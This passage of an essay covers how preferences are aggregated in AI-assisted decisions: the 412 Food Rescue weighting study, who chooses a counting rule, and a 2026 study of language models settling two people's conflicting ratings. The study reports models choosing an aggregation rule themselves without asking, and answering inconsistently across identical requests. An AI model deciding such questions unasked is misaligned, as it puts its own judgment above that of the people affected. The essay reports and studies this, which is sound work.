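A recipient gains 15.3 points when a staff member's model ranks it one place higher, and 1.8 points, about an eighth as much, when a donor's model does. One of the volunteer models belonged to a couple, so each partner had about 1.6 votes.

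The participants gave recipient organisations more weight as a group than volunteers. Because fewer volunteers took part, each volunteer's model still got slightly more votes than each recipient's, though one more volunteer would have reversed the order.

Support for giving the staff a large share of the vote also came from people outside the staff. If 15 people's proposals counted equally and all three staff members had asked for 100% of the vote, the other 12 would still have given the staff an average of 32.5%. That is more than any other group and well above the 13% that equal votes would give three people out of 23. Donors also gave their own group little weight, because they have no part in the process once the food leaves their premises.

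Participants favoured the staff because staff run the service and know the whole system. This argument from expertise left out the clients who eat the food, who perhaps had the most at stake but had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally know little about how the service works, and that the nonprofit didn't have their contact details for privacy reasons. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

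In a simulation using 1,760 past donations, the algorithm distributed food more evenly than the human dispatchers had. On a scale where 0 means perfect equality and 100 means one organisation gets everything, inequality fell from 68 to 42. The median distance from donor to recipient also fell, from 6.15 miles to 5.5. But Lee and colleagues didn't test the same models with equal votes, so the improvement isn't evidence for unequal votes. The weights also don't capture all of the staff's influence, because a dispatcher makes the final choice from the algorithm's top 12 recommendations.

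The case shows that people can accept having less influence than others when they help set the weights and know the reasons. Acceptance had limits even in this small group of volunteers. One participant called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it, but she trusted the nonprofit less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her.

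### Who chooses the rule

The participants at 412 Food Rescue chose the weights, but the researchers decided to average the participants' proposals and use Borda count. Three participants said they found it hard to think of alternatives. A developer could also let the public choose the aggregation rule, but it would need a rule for counting the votes on that choice.

When people vote on how to aggregate their preferences, the method used to count that vote can determine which method wins. Suppose 1,000 people form groups of 600, 200 and 200, and must choose between counting everyone once and averaging the three groups' approval rates. If each person votes for the method that gives them more influence, the 600 choose the direct count and the other 400 choose the average. The direct count wins with 60% if the developer counts everyone once in this vote, but the average wins with two thirds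 if the developer averages the groups' approval rates.

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to state the aggregation rule explicitly so that others can examine it. They ask who should have input on an AI constitution, but they don't say who may choose the rule. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the weights of different groups may need to change between stages of development, such as collecting data and setting training goals. They want the public to set those weights democratically, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers can't override the public with technical arguments.

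A council takes the choice away from the company, which is a gain, but its members still need a voting rule. An equal vote is the most defensible starting point, because any other requires someone to have already decided who deserves more. It still isn't neutral between the two groups in the example, because the 600 would have reason to welcome it and the 400 would not. People who start with an equal say may also use it to choose unequal weights, as 412 Food Rescue's participants did.

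Language models now make such choices in ordinary conversations, often without anyone noticing. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) asked three models to pick one of five options for two people, given both people's ratings. In one case, the person making the request rated option C 1 and option D 4, while the other person rated C 9 and D 4. C has the highest total, 10, and D has the highest minimum, 4. Choosing the highest total and choosing the highest minimum both satisfy anonymity, so requiring equal treatment doesn't determine which rule to use.

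Du tested models on 600 conflicts of this kind with invented ratings and 600 with real film ratings. When the request didn't say who should choose the rule, the models nearly always picked an option without asking. When the request told them to choose a reasonable rule themselves, they always picked one, but they favoured different rules.

| Model | Picked an option when nobody had said who chooses the rule | Picked the highest total when told to choose a rule, invented ratings | The same, film ratings |
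|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 79% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96% | 81% | 86% |

The models applied both rules without error when Du named the rule, so lack of ability doesn't explain the differences. They also didn't have settled policies, since repeating an identical request in a separate test changed the chosen option in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. Du tested only pairs of people with numerical ratings in a single exchange, and the results might differ for larger groups or longer conversations.

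The models behaved differently when the person making the request told them that she would choose the rule. They picked an option in only one of 3,600 conflicts, and almost always explained which option each rule would favour and asked her which rule to use. This keeps the choice away from the model but gives it to only one of the two people. In the case of C and D, she has an obvious reason to prefer the highest minimum. Giving both people an equal say would require the model to ask the other person as well.
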